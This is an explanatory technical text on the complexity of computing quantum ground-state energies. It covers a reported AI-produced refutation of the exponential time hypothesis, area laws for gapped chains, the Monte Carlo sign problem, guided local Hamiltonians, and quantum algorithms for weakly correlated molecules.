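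On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted ETH. The theorem, as Dias and Lima (2026) report in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, concerns an algorithm that counts all the solutions of a 3-SAT instance in time

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

Dividing the exponent by n leaves log log n / √log n, up to a constant. This ratio tends to zero, so for every ε > 0 the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(εn) steps once n is large enough. But the ratio falls very slowly. With natural logarithms, it is 0.71 for a million variables and still 0.36 for 10¹⁰⁰ variables.

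Dias and Lima explain one of OpenAI's methods with an example that can be restated as a guest list. The list must include Anna or Ben, and it must include Ben or Carl. Five of the eight possible lists satisfy both conditions, but Ben appears in both, so we can't count the solutions to each separately and multiply. The method replaces Ben in the second condition with a blend, (1 − T) × Ben + T × Carl, and the count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second condition mentions only Carl, so the conditions share no guest and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The line has slope −2, so extending it back to T = 0 gives 5, the correct answer. In large problems the curve has a higher degree and the conditions don't separate perfectly. Most of the proof is about limiting the extra computation these complications require.

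Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Anthropic published a separate refutation within hours. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's formal version proves a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but one still strong enough to refute ETH. Lean can check every step of a proof, but not whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Stefan Szeider of the Vienna University of Technology made this point to Tamindir and said he expected the proof to survive.

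Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are helping to organise an independent review of the claimed disproof. All three wrote that their participation does not certify the result, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Williams had long doubted ETH and told AFP that he felt vindicated (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). On 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) still described the question as open. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) already treats the hypothesis as false and begins repairing the results that relied on it.

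Neither algorithm is practical. Dias and Lima traced the constants in the sharpest version of OpenAI's proof. They found that, for formulas with a bounded number of conditions per variable, the proven running time stays above 2ⁿ until the number of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's method. For formulas with as many conditions as variables, he estimates that it now overtakes the best known algorithms at about 2⁴²⁰ conditions instead of 2³³⁸⁵⁸, which is still far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

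### What a refutation would change

A running time of 2^(n log log n / √log n) is still far from polynomial, so P ≠ NP and BQP ≠ QMA would be as plausible as before. The QMA-hardness proofs for electrons would also remain valid, because none of them assumes ETH.

If the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) were false, the lower bounds on running time would change. The local Hamiltonian problem contains 3-SAT, with one qubit for each variable, so ETH implies that an ordinary computer needs at least 2^(εn) steps, for some ε > 0, to find the ground-state energy of some Hamiltonians on n qubits. Without ETH this argument fails, but Brunner and colleagues offer a substitute from 1990, the satisfiability hypothesis. They prove it equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT with n variables can't be solved in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any ε > 0. Under this hypothesis, no ordinary computer can find the ground-state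 energy of every local Hamiltonian in 2^(n^0.99) steps. For 1,000 qubits, n^0.99 is 933, so the exponent stays close to n at the sizes that matter.

A refutation would also, in principle, speed up energy calculations for systems in which every term is a 3-SAT condition and the energy is the number of broken conditions. Majdoddin observes that the new methods can count the variable settings that satisfy exactly j conditions, for every j, in subexponential time if the number of conditions grows in proportion to the number of variables. These counts give all the energies of such a system, but the system is classical.

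No such transfer is known for general quantum systems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that a refutation speeds up problems that can be translated into 3-SAT without adding too many variables. It is unclear whether this includes problems whose solution must form a connected network, because the natural translation uses about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n cancels the gain. The obstacle is more fundamental for ground states, because a polynomial-time translation of the local Hamiltonian problem into 3-SAT would prove that QMA equals NP, which most specialists doubt.

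OpenAI and Anthropic have since claimed progress in the opposite direction. On 23 November each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant formulated in 1979. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that the result would not automatically prove P ≠ NP and that human experts had not yet published a full review.

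### A lower bound that rests on ETH

In *Learning the closest Slater determinant*, Paul, Zhao and Dai (2026) study how to find the determinant that best matches a given many-electron state. Hartree–Fock instead looks for the determinant with the lowest energy. Physicists might want the closest determinant to interpret a complicated state from a neural network or quantum device.

Their algorithm takes time m^poly(n, 1/ε) for n electrons in m one-electron states, where ε is the permitted shortfall in fidelity (the squared overlap between the two states). They also prove that no classical algorithm can do much better as n grows unless the multicoloured clique problem can be solved quickly, which an algorithm running in m^o(n) steps, with an exponent that grows more slowly than n, would make possible. The problem is to decide whether a network whose nodes have n colours contains one node of each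 colour, all linked to one another. The usual reason to believe that this needs m^Ω(n) steps is ETH, so refuting ETH would remove the support for the bound.

A slightly weaker bound should still hold. Take N points, some pairs of which are joined by lines, and ask whether three colours are enough to give joined points different colours. With no restriction on which pairs are joined, this problem is as hard as 3-SAT of about the same size. Split the points into √N groups, make a node for each valid colouring of a group (at most 3^√N per group), and link two nodes if their colourings are compatible. A valid colouring of all the points is then a clique of √N nodes, one from each group. An algorithm that found cliques in m^(n^0.9) steps would find it in about 3^(N^0.95) steps, which would contradict the satisfiability hypothesis.

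Paul and colleagues also show, without assuming ETH, that no classical or quantum algorithm can run in time polynomial in both m and 1/ε unless such computers can efficiently solve NP-hard problems. They found that if a search by small changes stops at a determinant with fidelity above 2/3, that determinant is guaranteed to be the best one.

### The best known worst-case algorithms

The standard classical method for n qubits stores the state as a list of 2ⁿ numbers, so each additional qubit doubles the memory. It repeatedly multiplies this list by the Hamiltonian, and the Lanczos algorithm combines the results into an estimate of the lowest energy. The number of multiplications grows only polynomially with the required precision, so the total number of operations is 2ⁿ times a polynomial. The record calculation on a magnesium atom used about 10¹⁵ determinants, roughly the number of entries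 in a 50-qubit state.

A quantum computer can reduce the exponential number of steps to about its square root. Measuring the energy of a random n-qubit state gives the ground state with probability of only about 2⁻ⁿ. A generalisation of Grover's algorithm raises this probability close to 1 in about 2^(n/2) rounds. With 100 qubits and one millisecond per round, that would take about 36,000 years. For 100 electrons in 100 orbitals, there are 10⁵⁸ determinants, so the algorithm would need about 10²⁹ rounds. Kammerlander and colleagues assume that a quadratic speedup like this is unlikely to make up for the overheads of early error-corrected machines, and look for larger speedups. They list ground-state energy among the problems for which researchers still need to identify suitable families of hard instances.

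*Beating Grover search for low-energy estimation and state preparation* (Buhrman, Gharibian and colleagues, 2024) gave the first quantum algorithms that need fewer than 2^(n/2) rounds for any Hamiltonian with few-particle terms. The algorithms allow an error of εM, where M is the total strength of all the terms. They are faster because many states have nearly the lowest energy. If each term acts on at most k qubits, one can choose a small fraction δ of the qubits so that the terms acting on them have at most a fraction kδ of the total strength. Completely scrambling these qubits in the ground state raises the energy by at most 2kδM. It also spreads the state over at least 2^(δn) independent states, so about that many must have energies within 4kδM of the minimum. A random starting state is correspondingly more likely to hit one of them, which reduces the number of rounds to about 2^((1−δ)n/2).

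The gain from this simple argument is small. For two-qubit terms and an error of 10% of M, δ is 1/80, and for 1,000 qubits the number of rounds falls from 2^500 to 2^493.75, a factor of about 76. That error is also far larger than the promise gap in the QMA-completeness theorems, so the improvement does not apply at the precision for which the problem is proven hard.

### Growth rates at realistic sizes

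The table compares four growth rates at two sizes. The n⁷ rate is for the version of coupled cluster theory that chemists treat as their standard for accurate energies.

| Growth | Where it occurs | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | Storing any state of n qubits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |
| 2^√n | Row-by-row search on a square grid of n spins | 1,024 | 3.3 × 10⁹ |
| 2^(10√n) | The same growth with a worse constant | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁹⁵ |
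| n⁷ | Coupled cluster theory | 10¹⁴ | 10²¹ |

The fastest supercomputers perform about 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, n⁷ operations take a tenth of a millisecond for n = 100 and 17 minutes for n = 1,000, while 2ⁿ operations take about 40,000 years for n = 100.

The running times 2^√n and 2^(10√n) are both subexponential, and a theorem would normally describe both as 2^O(√n). For n = 100, the first is about a thousand operations and the second equals exhaustive search. For n = 1,000, they differ by a factor of more than 10^85. Although 2^√n is not polynomial, it stays below n⁷ until n reaches about 8,300. A proof that no polynomial method exists for some class of molecules would therefore not rule out a method that, for a thousand electrons, takes fewer operations than the n⁷ method chemists already use.

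## Proofs that restricted problems are easier

Researchers have proved that ground-state energies are easier to compute under some restrictions. The best-studied are a spectral gap, a larger permitted error, interactions that random sampling can handle, and a good first guess at the ground state. Most stable molecules probably meet at least one of these conditions, but researchers have rarely proved this for a particular molecule.

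### How a gap limits entanglement

A family of systems is gapped if its spectral gap stays above some fixed amount however large the system gets. The clearest results concern chains, in which each particle interacts only with its neighbours. If one cuts a chain in two, one can write any state of the whole as

|ψ⟩ = Σⱼ λⱼ |aⱼ⟩|bⱼ⟩

where the states |aⱼ⟩ of the left part are orthogonal to one another, as are the states |bⱼ⟩ of the right part, and the numbers λⱼ² add up to 1. The entanglement entropy is S = −Σ λⱼ² ln λⱼ². It is zero if the sum has a single term, and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if the two parts share one singlet. For 100 qubits cut in the middle, the sum can have 2⁵⁰ terms and the entropy can reach about 35.

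Hastings (2007), in *An Area Law for One Dimensional Quantum Systems*, proved that the entropy across any cut of a gapped chain with a unique ground state stays below a limit that does not depend on the chain's length. Physicists call this an area law, because the entropy depends on the boundary between the parts and not on their size, and the boundary in a chain is a single point. The limit is

c₀ ξ′ ln(ξ′) ln(D) 2^(ξ′ ln D)

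where D is the number of states per particle, c₀ is a constant and ξ′ is a length that grows in proportion to the interaction strength divided by the gap. For qubits with ξ′ = 12 and c₀ = 1, the limit is about 6,600. No chain of fewer than about 19,000 qubits can reach that entropy in any state, so the formula is informative only for very long chains.

Distant parts of a gapped system are almost uncorrelated, but this alone does not prove the area law, because, as Hastings points out, some states have weak correlations and large entanglement. He instead argues by contradiction, supposing that the entropy across some cut exceeds the limit. Because of the gap, a measurement near a cut can distinguish the ground state from a state in which the two sides are independent, and he shows that neighbouring segments must therefore share a lot of information. The entropy of a double-length segment is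 then less than the sum of the entropies of its halves. Each doubling lowers the entropy per particle by a fixed amount, so after enough doublings it would be negative, which is impossible. A smaller gap requires more doublings, so the limit grows exponentially with one over the gap.

A later proof by Arad, Kitaev, Landau and Vazirani, which *Quantum Hamiltonian Complexity* (2014) reviews, starts with an unentangled state that overlaps slightly with the ground state. It then applies an operator that preserves the ground state and shrinks every excited state. If the operator improves the overlap faster than it adds entanglement, the area law follows.

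Low entanglement permits a short description. In a matrix product state, the amplitude of an arrangement i₁, i₂, …, i_N is

tr[A₁(i₁) A₂(i₂) … A_N(i_N)]

where each A is a small matrix that depends on the state of one particle. The number of rows, k, is the bond dimension. For the state (|00…0⟩ + |11…1⟩)/√2, two rows are enough. Apart from the factor 1/√2, A(0) has a 1 in its upper left corner and zeros elsewhere, and A(1) has a 1 in its lower right corner. A string of equal digits gives a trace of 1, and any mixed string gives 0. With k = 50, a matrix product state of 100 qubits takes 500,000 numbers, compared with about 10³⁰ for a general state.

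Hastings proved that the ground state of a gapped chain can be approximated by a matrix product state whose bond dimension grows only polynomially with the chain's length. A classical computer can calculate the energy of such a state in polynomial time, so the energy problem for gapped chains is in NP.

### An efficient algorithm for gapped chains

Even when a ground state has a short description, that description may be hard to find. Landau, Vazirani and Vidick (2013), in *A polynomial-time algorithm for the ground state of 1D gapped local Hamiltonians*, gave a randomised algorithm that finds one in polynomial time. The algorithm extends the classical method for a line of particles, which works from one end to the other.

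In the quantum case the part already treated can be entangled with the rest, so the algorithm has to keep track of how the two parts join. Once the join is fixed, the algorithm can optimize the left and right parts separately. A list of all possible joins would be exponentially long, but the area law guarantees that for any one cut there is a fair approximation to the ground state whose join there needs only a constant number of terms. A list of polynomial length covers all such joins.

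The algorithm moves along the chain and keeps a short list of states of the particles it has passed. These states can be combined into the left part of a good approximation to the ground state. At each new particle, it takes four steps:

1. It adds the particle, which multiplies the list by the number of states a particle can have.
2. For each possible join, it solves a small optimisation problem and keeps only the best left parts. The list is short again, but the error has grown.
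3. It trims the matrices to a fixed polynomial size, which adds a little more error.
4. It applies an operator that shrinks the excited states, like the one in the later proof of the area law. The error falls to a small constant divided by the chain's length n.

Each of the last three steps brings back down one quantity that other steps enlarge (the length of the list, the size of the matrices or the error), which keeps all three under control along the chain. Finally, the algorithm minimises the energy within the space that the list spans.

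The running time is polynomial in the number of particles n, but the exponent is 2^O(log³d/ε), where d is the number of states per particle and ε is the gap, measured in units of the strongest interaction. If the unspecified constant in the exponent were 1, a chain of n qubits with a gap of 0.1 would take about n¹⁰²⁴ steps, which is slower than exhaustive search for chains of fewer than about 14,000 qubits.

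*A polynomial-time algorithm for the ground state of one-dimensional gapped Hamiltonians* (2014) contends that the 2013 algorithm is efficient only for "almost frustration-free" chains. In a frustration-free system, a single state minimizes the energy of every interaction. The paper proposes a deterministic algorithm for all gapped chains, which puts the problem in P.

In *Rigorous RG algorithms and area laws for low energy eigenstates in 1D*, Arad, Landau and colleagues (2016) join segments in pairs instead of adding one particle at a time. For frustration-free chains with a unique ground state, the gap then affects only a constant factor in the running time, not the exponent. They also handle chains with polynomially many ground states, and some gapless chains with few low-energy states, in n^O(log n) steps. A practical version of their method ran five to ten times slower than the density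 matrix renormalization group, which also optimises matrix product states. It was similarly accurate, and sometimes more accurate for chains with many ground states.

### Chains whose gap shrinks

The proofs fail if the gap shrinks as the chain grows. Schuch, Cirac and Verstraete (2008), in *The computational difficulty of finding MPS ground states*, constructed chains whose gap shrinks only polynomially and whose ground states are matrix product states of polynomial size. Finding these ground states is still at least as hard as factoring large numbers, and it is NP-hard if the chains may have several ground states.

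The construction starts from the QMA-complete chain of Aharonov, Gottesman, Irani and Kempe, but encodes only classical computations. The history state is then a superposition of polynomially many nearly classical strings, so it has little entanglement. For factoring, the computation checks a proposed pair of prime factors. Only the correct pair passes, so the ground state is unique and one can read the factors from the matrices of its matrix product form.

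For a computation of T steps, the gap in these chains is about 1/T² times the strength of the terms that advance the computation. With a million steps and terms of 10 electronvolts, the gap would be about 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts, and heat would excite the chain at temperatures above roughly a tenth of a microkelvin. Schuch and colleagues make the terms that rule out invalid arrangements stronger by a factor of T², so the gap is far smaller still relative to the strongest interactions. They also show that no method based on matrix product states can always certify that it has found the ground state, unless every puzzle in NP that has no solution has a short proof that none exists.

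A shrinking gap can also permit much more entanglement. Irani (2009), in *Ground State Entanglement in One Dimensional Translationally Invariant Quantum Systems*, found chains with the same interaction between every pair of neighbours, a polynomially small gap, and a ground state whose entanglement entropy grows in proportion to the length of a segment of the chain. Matrix product states of polynomial size cannot describe these ground states. At an ordinary critical point, where a material passes from one phase to another, the entropy grows only logarithmically.

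The range of the interactions also matters. *Many body physics from a quantum information perspective* (2010) cites gapped chains with long-range interactions whose entropy grows logarithmically. Hastings assumes interactions of limited range and strength, but electrons repel one another at any distance, so the theorems do not directly cover even a long, thin molecule with a large gap.

### Grids, solids and the undecidable gap

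Cutting a chain of particles in two crosses one link, while cutting a square grid of n particles in two crosses about √n links. If each link takes five terms to describe, the cut through the grid takes about 5^√n terms, which is about 10 million for 100 particles and 10²² for 1,000.

In two and three dimensions, the area law is mostly unproven. *Entanglement and ground states of gapped Hamiltonians* (2008) describes it as widely believed but notes that Hastings's one-dimensional theorem was then the only general proof. In 2021, Anshu, Arad and David Gosset proved a version for two-dimensional systems that are frustration-free and have a gap in every local region.

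But even a general area law would not make gapped systems on grids easy in the worst case. Finding the ground-state energy of Barahona's spin glass on a flat grid in a magnetic field is NP-hard. The model's energies are whole numbers, so its lowest excited state lies at least one unit above its ground states. Its spins are classical, so it has a ground state with no entanglement.

Calculating with a grid state can also be hard, even after it has been found. Projected entangled pair states extend matrix product states to grids, with one small table per particle linked to its four neighbours. Computing the energy requires summing over all the links, and *Contracting projected entangled pair states is average-case hard* (2018) proves that such sums are hard even for typical random tables.

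No general procedure can decide whether a material is gapped. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved this for infinite square grids with the same interaction between all neighbours. Their proof converts any computer program into an interaction for which the grid's gap depends on whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program, so none can always decide whether a grid is gapped. A grid of this kind can appear gapped at every size a computer could examine and lose its gap at a larger one.

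The theorem concerns infinite systems, and each particle in its construction has an enormous number of states. For a molecule, a computer can always calculate the gap in principle, though this may take too long. Physicists have proved gaps for particular models, and the theorem only rules out a single test that works for every model.

### Larger errors

For particles on a grid, it is easy to compute the ground-state energy to within a small fixed error per interaction. In one example, n qubits sit on a square grid with 2n interactions between neighbours, each with an energy between 0 and 1. Cutting the grid into 4 × 4 blocks and ignoring the interactions between blocks removes a quarter of the interactions. Each block has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 amplitudes, so a computer can solve it exactly and add up the results. The sum is too low by at most a quarter of the number of interactions. Blocks of 6 ×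 6 reduce this to a sixth but have about 7 × 10¹⁰ amplitudes each. For any fixed error per interaction, the work grows only in proportion to n, and the same method works in three dimensions.

When each particle has many neighbours, a simpler approximation works. A spin cannot form a singlet with all its neighbours, so the more it has, the less entanglement it can share with each. Consider one spin with antiferromagnetic Heisenberg interactions with D others. Its exact lowest energy is −(D + 2), while the best product state, in which no spins are entangled, has energy −D:

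| Neighbours D | Exact energy per interaction | Best product state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 100 | −1.02 | −1 |

Fernando Brandão and Aram Harrow proved in *Product-state Approximations to Quantum Ground States* (2013) that whenever every particle has many neighbours, some product state comes close to the lowest energy per interaction. A product state has a short classical description, so estimating the energy to this precision is in NP.

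In hard instances at fixed relative error, if they exist, each particle must therefore interact with only a few others, and the network of interactions must be too well connected to split into blocks. The quantum PCP conjecture is that such systems exist and that estimating their energy to this accuracy is QMA-hard.

The quantum PCP conjecture is modeled on the PCP theorem for classical problems. When each guest-list condition names three people, a random list satisfies 7/8 of the conditions on average. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish sets of conditions that can all be satisfied at once from sets in which no list satisfies more than slightly over 7/8. The local Hamiltonian problem includes these conditions as a special case, so it is already NP-hard to solve to within a fixed relative error. If the conjecture is true, this approximation is QMA-hard, and even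 rough estimates would lack short classical evidence if QMA is larger than NP.

Hastings noticed that the conjecture requires systems in which no circuit of fixed depth prepares a low-energy state, a consequence that might be easier to prove. Otherwise, a short quantum circuit could always prepare a state of nearly the lowest energy, and its list of gates would serve as classical evidence because an ordinary computer could calculate the energy from it. For example, after three layers of two-qubit gates, each qubit depends on at most eight starting qubits, so the energy of an interaction between two qubits depends on at most 16.

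Michael Freedman and Hastings conjectured in 2013 that such systems exist, and Anurag Anshu, Nikolas Breuckmann and Chinmay Nirkhe proved it in 2022. Under their NLTS ("no low-energy trivial states") theorem, for some ε > 0 there are systems of n qubits in which every state with energy below εn requires a circuit whose depth grows with n. The systems come from quantum error-correcting codes. Their ground states are entangled but easy for an ordinary computer to describe and simulate, so the theorem does not prove the quantum PCP conjecture.

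Such systems cannot exist on an ordinary grid with short-range interactions, because one can prepare the ground state of each block separately with a circuit whose depth depends only on the block's size.

| Permitted error, relative to the total strength of the interactions | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Exponentially small | PSPACE-complete |
| Inverse polynomial in the number of particles | QMA-complete |
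| Small fixed fraction, any network | NP-hard, and QMA-hard if the quantum PCP conjecture is true |
| Small fixed fraction, many neighbours per particle | In NP, because a product state is good enough |
| Small fixed fraction, grid with short-range interactions | Polynomial time |

Chemical accuracy for a whole molecule belongs in the second row. The permitted error stays at 1 kcal/mol while the energy grows with the number of electrons, so the relative error must shrink in inverse proportion to the molecule's size. Chan's rule of thumb is 23 kcal/mol of correlation energy per electron pair. A molecule with 100 pairs therefore has about 2,300 kcal/mol of correlation energy, and chemical accuracy is 0.04% of that. For 1,000 pairs it is 0.004%.

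An error of 1 kcal/mol per electron pair belongs in the rows for a fixed fraction because it is about 4% of the correlation energy, but it could total 100 kcal/mol in the molecule with 100 pairs. A chemist who wants a reaction barrier needs an accuracy between a fixed error per pair and a fixed total error, since errors far from the reacting bond mostly cancel.

### Monte Carlo and the sign problem

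Repeatedly applying 1 − τH, for small τ, to almost any starting state leaves mostly the ground state, because each application shrinks the excited states relative to it. A large system has too many amplitudes to store, so quantum Monte Carlo methods represent them with random walkers. Each walker occupies one arrangement x of the particles and moves to another arrangement y with probability proportional to −H(y, x), where H(y, x) is the matrix entry connecting the two.

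This works if all the entries between different arrangements are negative or zero. If some are positive, the corresponding moves would have negative probabilities. The program can instead give each walker a plus or minus sign, but this causes the sign problem, in which positive and negative walkers nearly cancel and the result is a small difference between large random numbers.

The average sign of the walkers typically falls exponentially with system size. If it is 0.5 for 10 particles, it would be about 0.001 for 100 particles and 10⁻³⁰ for 1,000. The number of samples needed for an error of 1% would then grow from 40,000 to about 10¹⁰ and then to about 10⁶⁴.

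Some systems have no sign problem, including bosons such as the atoms of liquid helium-4, and ferromagnets. In others, a change of description removes it. In the Heisenberg antiferromagnet, the interaction swaps two opposite spins with an amplitude of +2, which is the wrong sign. On a square grid coloured like a chessboard, rotating the axes of every black spin by 180° around Z changes the amplitude to −2 for every pair of neighbours. A triangle of spins cannot be coloured this way, so the sign problem remains. The same method works for the Hubbard model on a chessboard grid with exactly one electron per site. Adding or removing electrons, as in copper-oxide superconductors, brings the sign problem back.

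In 2005 Matthias Troyer and Uwe-Jens Wiese proved that a general cure for the sign problem would solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. They took Barahona's three-dimensional spin glass and wrote its interactions with X operators instead of Z. The interactions then flip spins, and about half of them have the wrong sign. Without the signs, the system is an ordinary ferromagnet, which Monte Carlo handles easily. The signs are the only obstacle, so a method that always cured the sign problem would find the ground state of the spin glass.

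However, the same spin glass has no sign problem when written with Z operators, because then no interaction flips a spin. Finding its lowest-energy arrangement is still NP-hard, and Monte Carlo programs get stuck in arrangements with higher energy. The absence of a sign problem therefore does not guarantee that a system is easy to solve. Troyer and Wiese's theorem also concerns only a general cure for the sign problem, so it does not rule out a cure for a particular kind of molecule.

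Quantum Monte Carlo simulations of molecules usually have a sign problem because the wavefunction changes sign when two electrons trade places. Chemists often get around it by taking the signs from a trial state and using the walkers to compute only the magnitudes. The resulting energy is never below the true one, and it is exact if the trial state has the right signs everywhere.

### Starting from a guiding state

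When a quantum computer measures the energy of a given state, it obtains the ground-state energy with probability p, the squared overlap between that state and the ground state. If p is 0.1, about ten attempts are enough. QMA-hardness comes from the difficulty of finding a state with a useful overlap, so Sevag Gharibian and François Le Gall defined a problem whose input includes one.

The guided local Hamiltonian problem is the local Hamiltonian problem with an extra input, a short classical description of a guiding state whose squared overlap with the ground state is at least δ. The Hamiltonian is scaled so that its energies have magnitude at most 1. A quantum computer can solve the problem efficiently if it can prepare the guiding state and δ is not too small.

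The problem is also BQP-hard when the promise gap shrinks polynomially, so an efficient classical method for solving it could predict the output of any quantum computer. The proof uses Kitaev's history state, but without a witness. Suppose a circuit has 1,000 gates, preceded by 9,000 steps that do nothing. The history state then covers 10,001 moments, and in 9,001 of them the qubits are still in their starting state. A superposition of those early moments alone is easy to write down, and its squared overlap with the history state is 0.90. The proof makes the term that checks the output so weak that the ground state stays close to the history state whether or not the circuit accepts.

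Gharibian and Le Gall showed that an ordinary computer can solve the problem if the promise gap and the overlap are both fixed. The computer applies a polynomial in H to the guiding state, which amplifies the parts of the state with energies below a and suppresses those with energies above b. To separate energies that differ by ε, the polynomial needs a degree of about 1/ε. If each row of H has ten non-zero entries, evaluating the polynomial means following about 10^(1/ε) paths. That is 10¹⁰ paths for an error of 10% of the energy range, but 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for 0.1%.

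Waite, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Physically-Motivated Guiding States for Local Hamiltonians*, extended the hardness result to guiding states like those that chemists and physicists use:

- matrix product states
- fixed-weight states, in which every arrangement has the same number of ones, as in a molecule with a fixed number of electrons
- Gaussian states, which describe electrons that do not interact
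- Fendley states, which come from exactly solvable spin models

They also proved that a guided version of the Hubbard model is BQP-complete on square and triangular lattices, with or without magnetic fields. So even with realistic guesses at the ground state, classical computers can't efficiently solve the worst case at inverse-polynomial precision unless they can efficiently solve every problem a quantum computer can. However, the hard instances encode arbitrary quantum computations, which molecules don't necessarily do.

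Waite and colleagues caution that a quantum computer may not be able to prepare a state efficiently even if the state has a short description. They call the useful cases a "Goldilocks zone", where the guiding state has a short description, a quantum computer can prepare it, and an ordinary computer can sample from it. Researchers can compare quantum and classical methods on equal terms in this zone.

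The theorems also assume that someone has already found the guiding state. Rigorous methods for constructing one remain an open problem.

### Why simple states lose their overlap

The usual candidate is the Hartree–Fock determinant. For the two-site Hubbard model with t = 1 and U = 10, the determinant that puts both electrons in the orbital shared equally between the sites has a squared overlap of 0.69 with the ground state. Squared overlaps of independent systems multiply, so the value is 0.69² for two separate copies, 0.02 for ten and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ for 100. A quantum computer that started from this determinant would need more than 10¹⁶ attempts to measure the ground-state energy of 100 copies together, although it could solve each copy separately in one or two.

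The overlap decays more slowly, but still exponentially, if the determinant is a good approximation. If the squared overlap is 0.95 per unit, it is 0.006 for 100 units and 5 × 10⁻²³ for 1,000. Leimkuhler and colleagues write the overlap as proportional to e^(−ξn) for n orbitals, where the constant ξ depends on the system, and note that chemists sometimes call this the Van Vleck orthogonality catastrophe. Calculations on iron–sulfur clusters show the same decline in molecules of practical interest.

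The energies of independent units add, so the determinant's energy error per unit stays the same as units are added, while its overlap with the ground state vanishes. Landau and colleagues use an inequality that relates energy to overlap. If a state's energy is δ above the ground-state energy and the gap is Δ, its squared overlap with the ground state is at least 1 − δ/Δ. With Chan's figure of about 1 electronvolt of correlation energy per electron pair and a gap of 5 electronvolts, this lower bound is negative, and therefore uninformative, for the Hartree–Fock determinant of a molecule with more than five pairs. The actual overlap can still be large at that size, but a large enough molecule needs a better starting state.

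### A quantum algorithm for weakly correlated molecules

Leimkuhler and colleagues avoid the decay by letting the quantum computer improve the determinant. They prove that their algorithm works for any molecule that satisfies three assumptions:

1. The Hartree–Fock calculation converges in polynomial time with a low exponent.
2. The spectral gap stays above a fixed value Δ, whatever the size of the molecule, while the Hamiltonian changes gradually from the Hartree–Fock (average-field) version to the full one.
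3. The energy scale grows in proportion to the size of the molecule, for a fixed type of basis.

The quantum computer starts in the determinant, which is the exact ground state of the Hartree–Fock Hamiltonian, and slowly switches on the full interaction. If the change is slow enough compared with the gap, the state stays close to the ground state throughout. The time needed grows roughly as n/Δ² for n spin orbitals and gap Δ. The quantum computer then measures how the state evolves over short periods, and a classical computer extracts the energy from these data.

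The number of operations grows roughly as n^4.8/ε² for an energy error ε, or as n^4.8 + n^3.8/ε if the hardware can run longer circuits. The error stays fixed as the total energy grows, so the algorithm reaches chemical accuracy for the whole molecule, within the range of errors where the general problem is QMA-hard. The number of operations in the standard coupled cluster method grows as n⁷, and its error has no guaranteed bound.

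The exponent of 4.8 follows only partly from the assumptions. Leimkuhler and colleagues also use observed growth rates, including a fit in which the total strength of the Hamiltonian's terms grows as n^1.8 for a pair of amino acids in water. The exponent approaches 4.8 only with increasingly elaborate ways of splitting the evolution into steps. It is 6.2 with the simplest method they consider and 5.5 with the next. They estimate that each of the many steps in a full calculation for 40 spin orbitals would take 71 seconds on an error-corrected machine with about 89,000 physical qubits, or 142 seconds with 44,000.

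To test the assumption about the gap, they calculated the Hartree–Fock orbital gap for helical chains of up to 64 units of the amino acid alanine. This gap is the energy difference between the highest occupied and the lowest empty orbital.

| Alanine units | Hartree–Fock orbital gap (eV) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.32 |
| 16 | 9.32 |
| 32 | 8.76 |
| 64 | 8.50 |

The orbital gap levels off as the chain grows. In a model of the surrounding water, it falls only from 14.67 electronvolts at four units to 14.45 at 64. As Leimkuhler and colleagues acknowledge, though, the assumption concerns the spectral gap, not the orbital gap. They followed the spectral gap along the whole path only for a single unit, with at most 12 electrons in 12 orbitals, and it shrank steadily to 7.50 electronvolts at the end. A more complete treatment of correlation put the lowest excitation at 5.20 electronvolts for one unit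 and 5.02 for two. These results are encouraging, but the assumption has been checked only for very short chains.

The assumption can fail when bonds stretch. Leimkuhler and colleagues cite calculations on a stretched nitrogen molecule in which the gap was smallest partway along the path and shrank further as the bond lengthened. Reactions break and form bonds, so a molecule that satisfies the assumption at its equilibrium geometry may violate it at the transition state, whose energy determines the reaction rate.

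Leimkuhler and Whaley (2026), in *Barriers to dequantization of near-term molecular electronic structure methods*, suggest that classical methods are adequate for weakly correlated molecules, which a single simple reference state describes well. They see no scalable and accurate classical method for strongly correlated molecules, which include many catalysts. They prove that certain quantum circuits used for strongly correlated molecules are hard to simulate classically in the worst case. This does not show that the molecules' energies are hard to compute, since a classical method can calculate an energy without simulating the circuit.

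## Random systems and matter at real temperatures

Researchers have studied how hard typical systems are, rather than the worst ones, in two ways. Some draw Hamiltonians at random and ask how hard most of them are to solve. Others start from the fact that real matter settles into some state on its own, and ask what this implies about how hard that state is to predict.

### Hardness on average

A problem is hard on average if no efficient method solves more than a certain fraction of the instances drawn from a given distribution. Kammerlander and colleagues point out that an average-case result matters for an application only if the distribution represents the instances that arise there.

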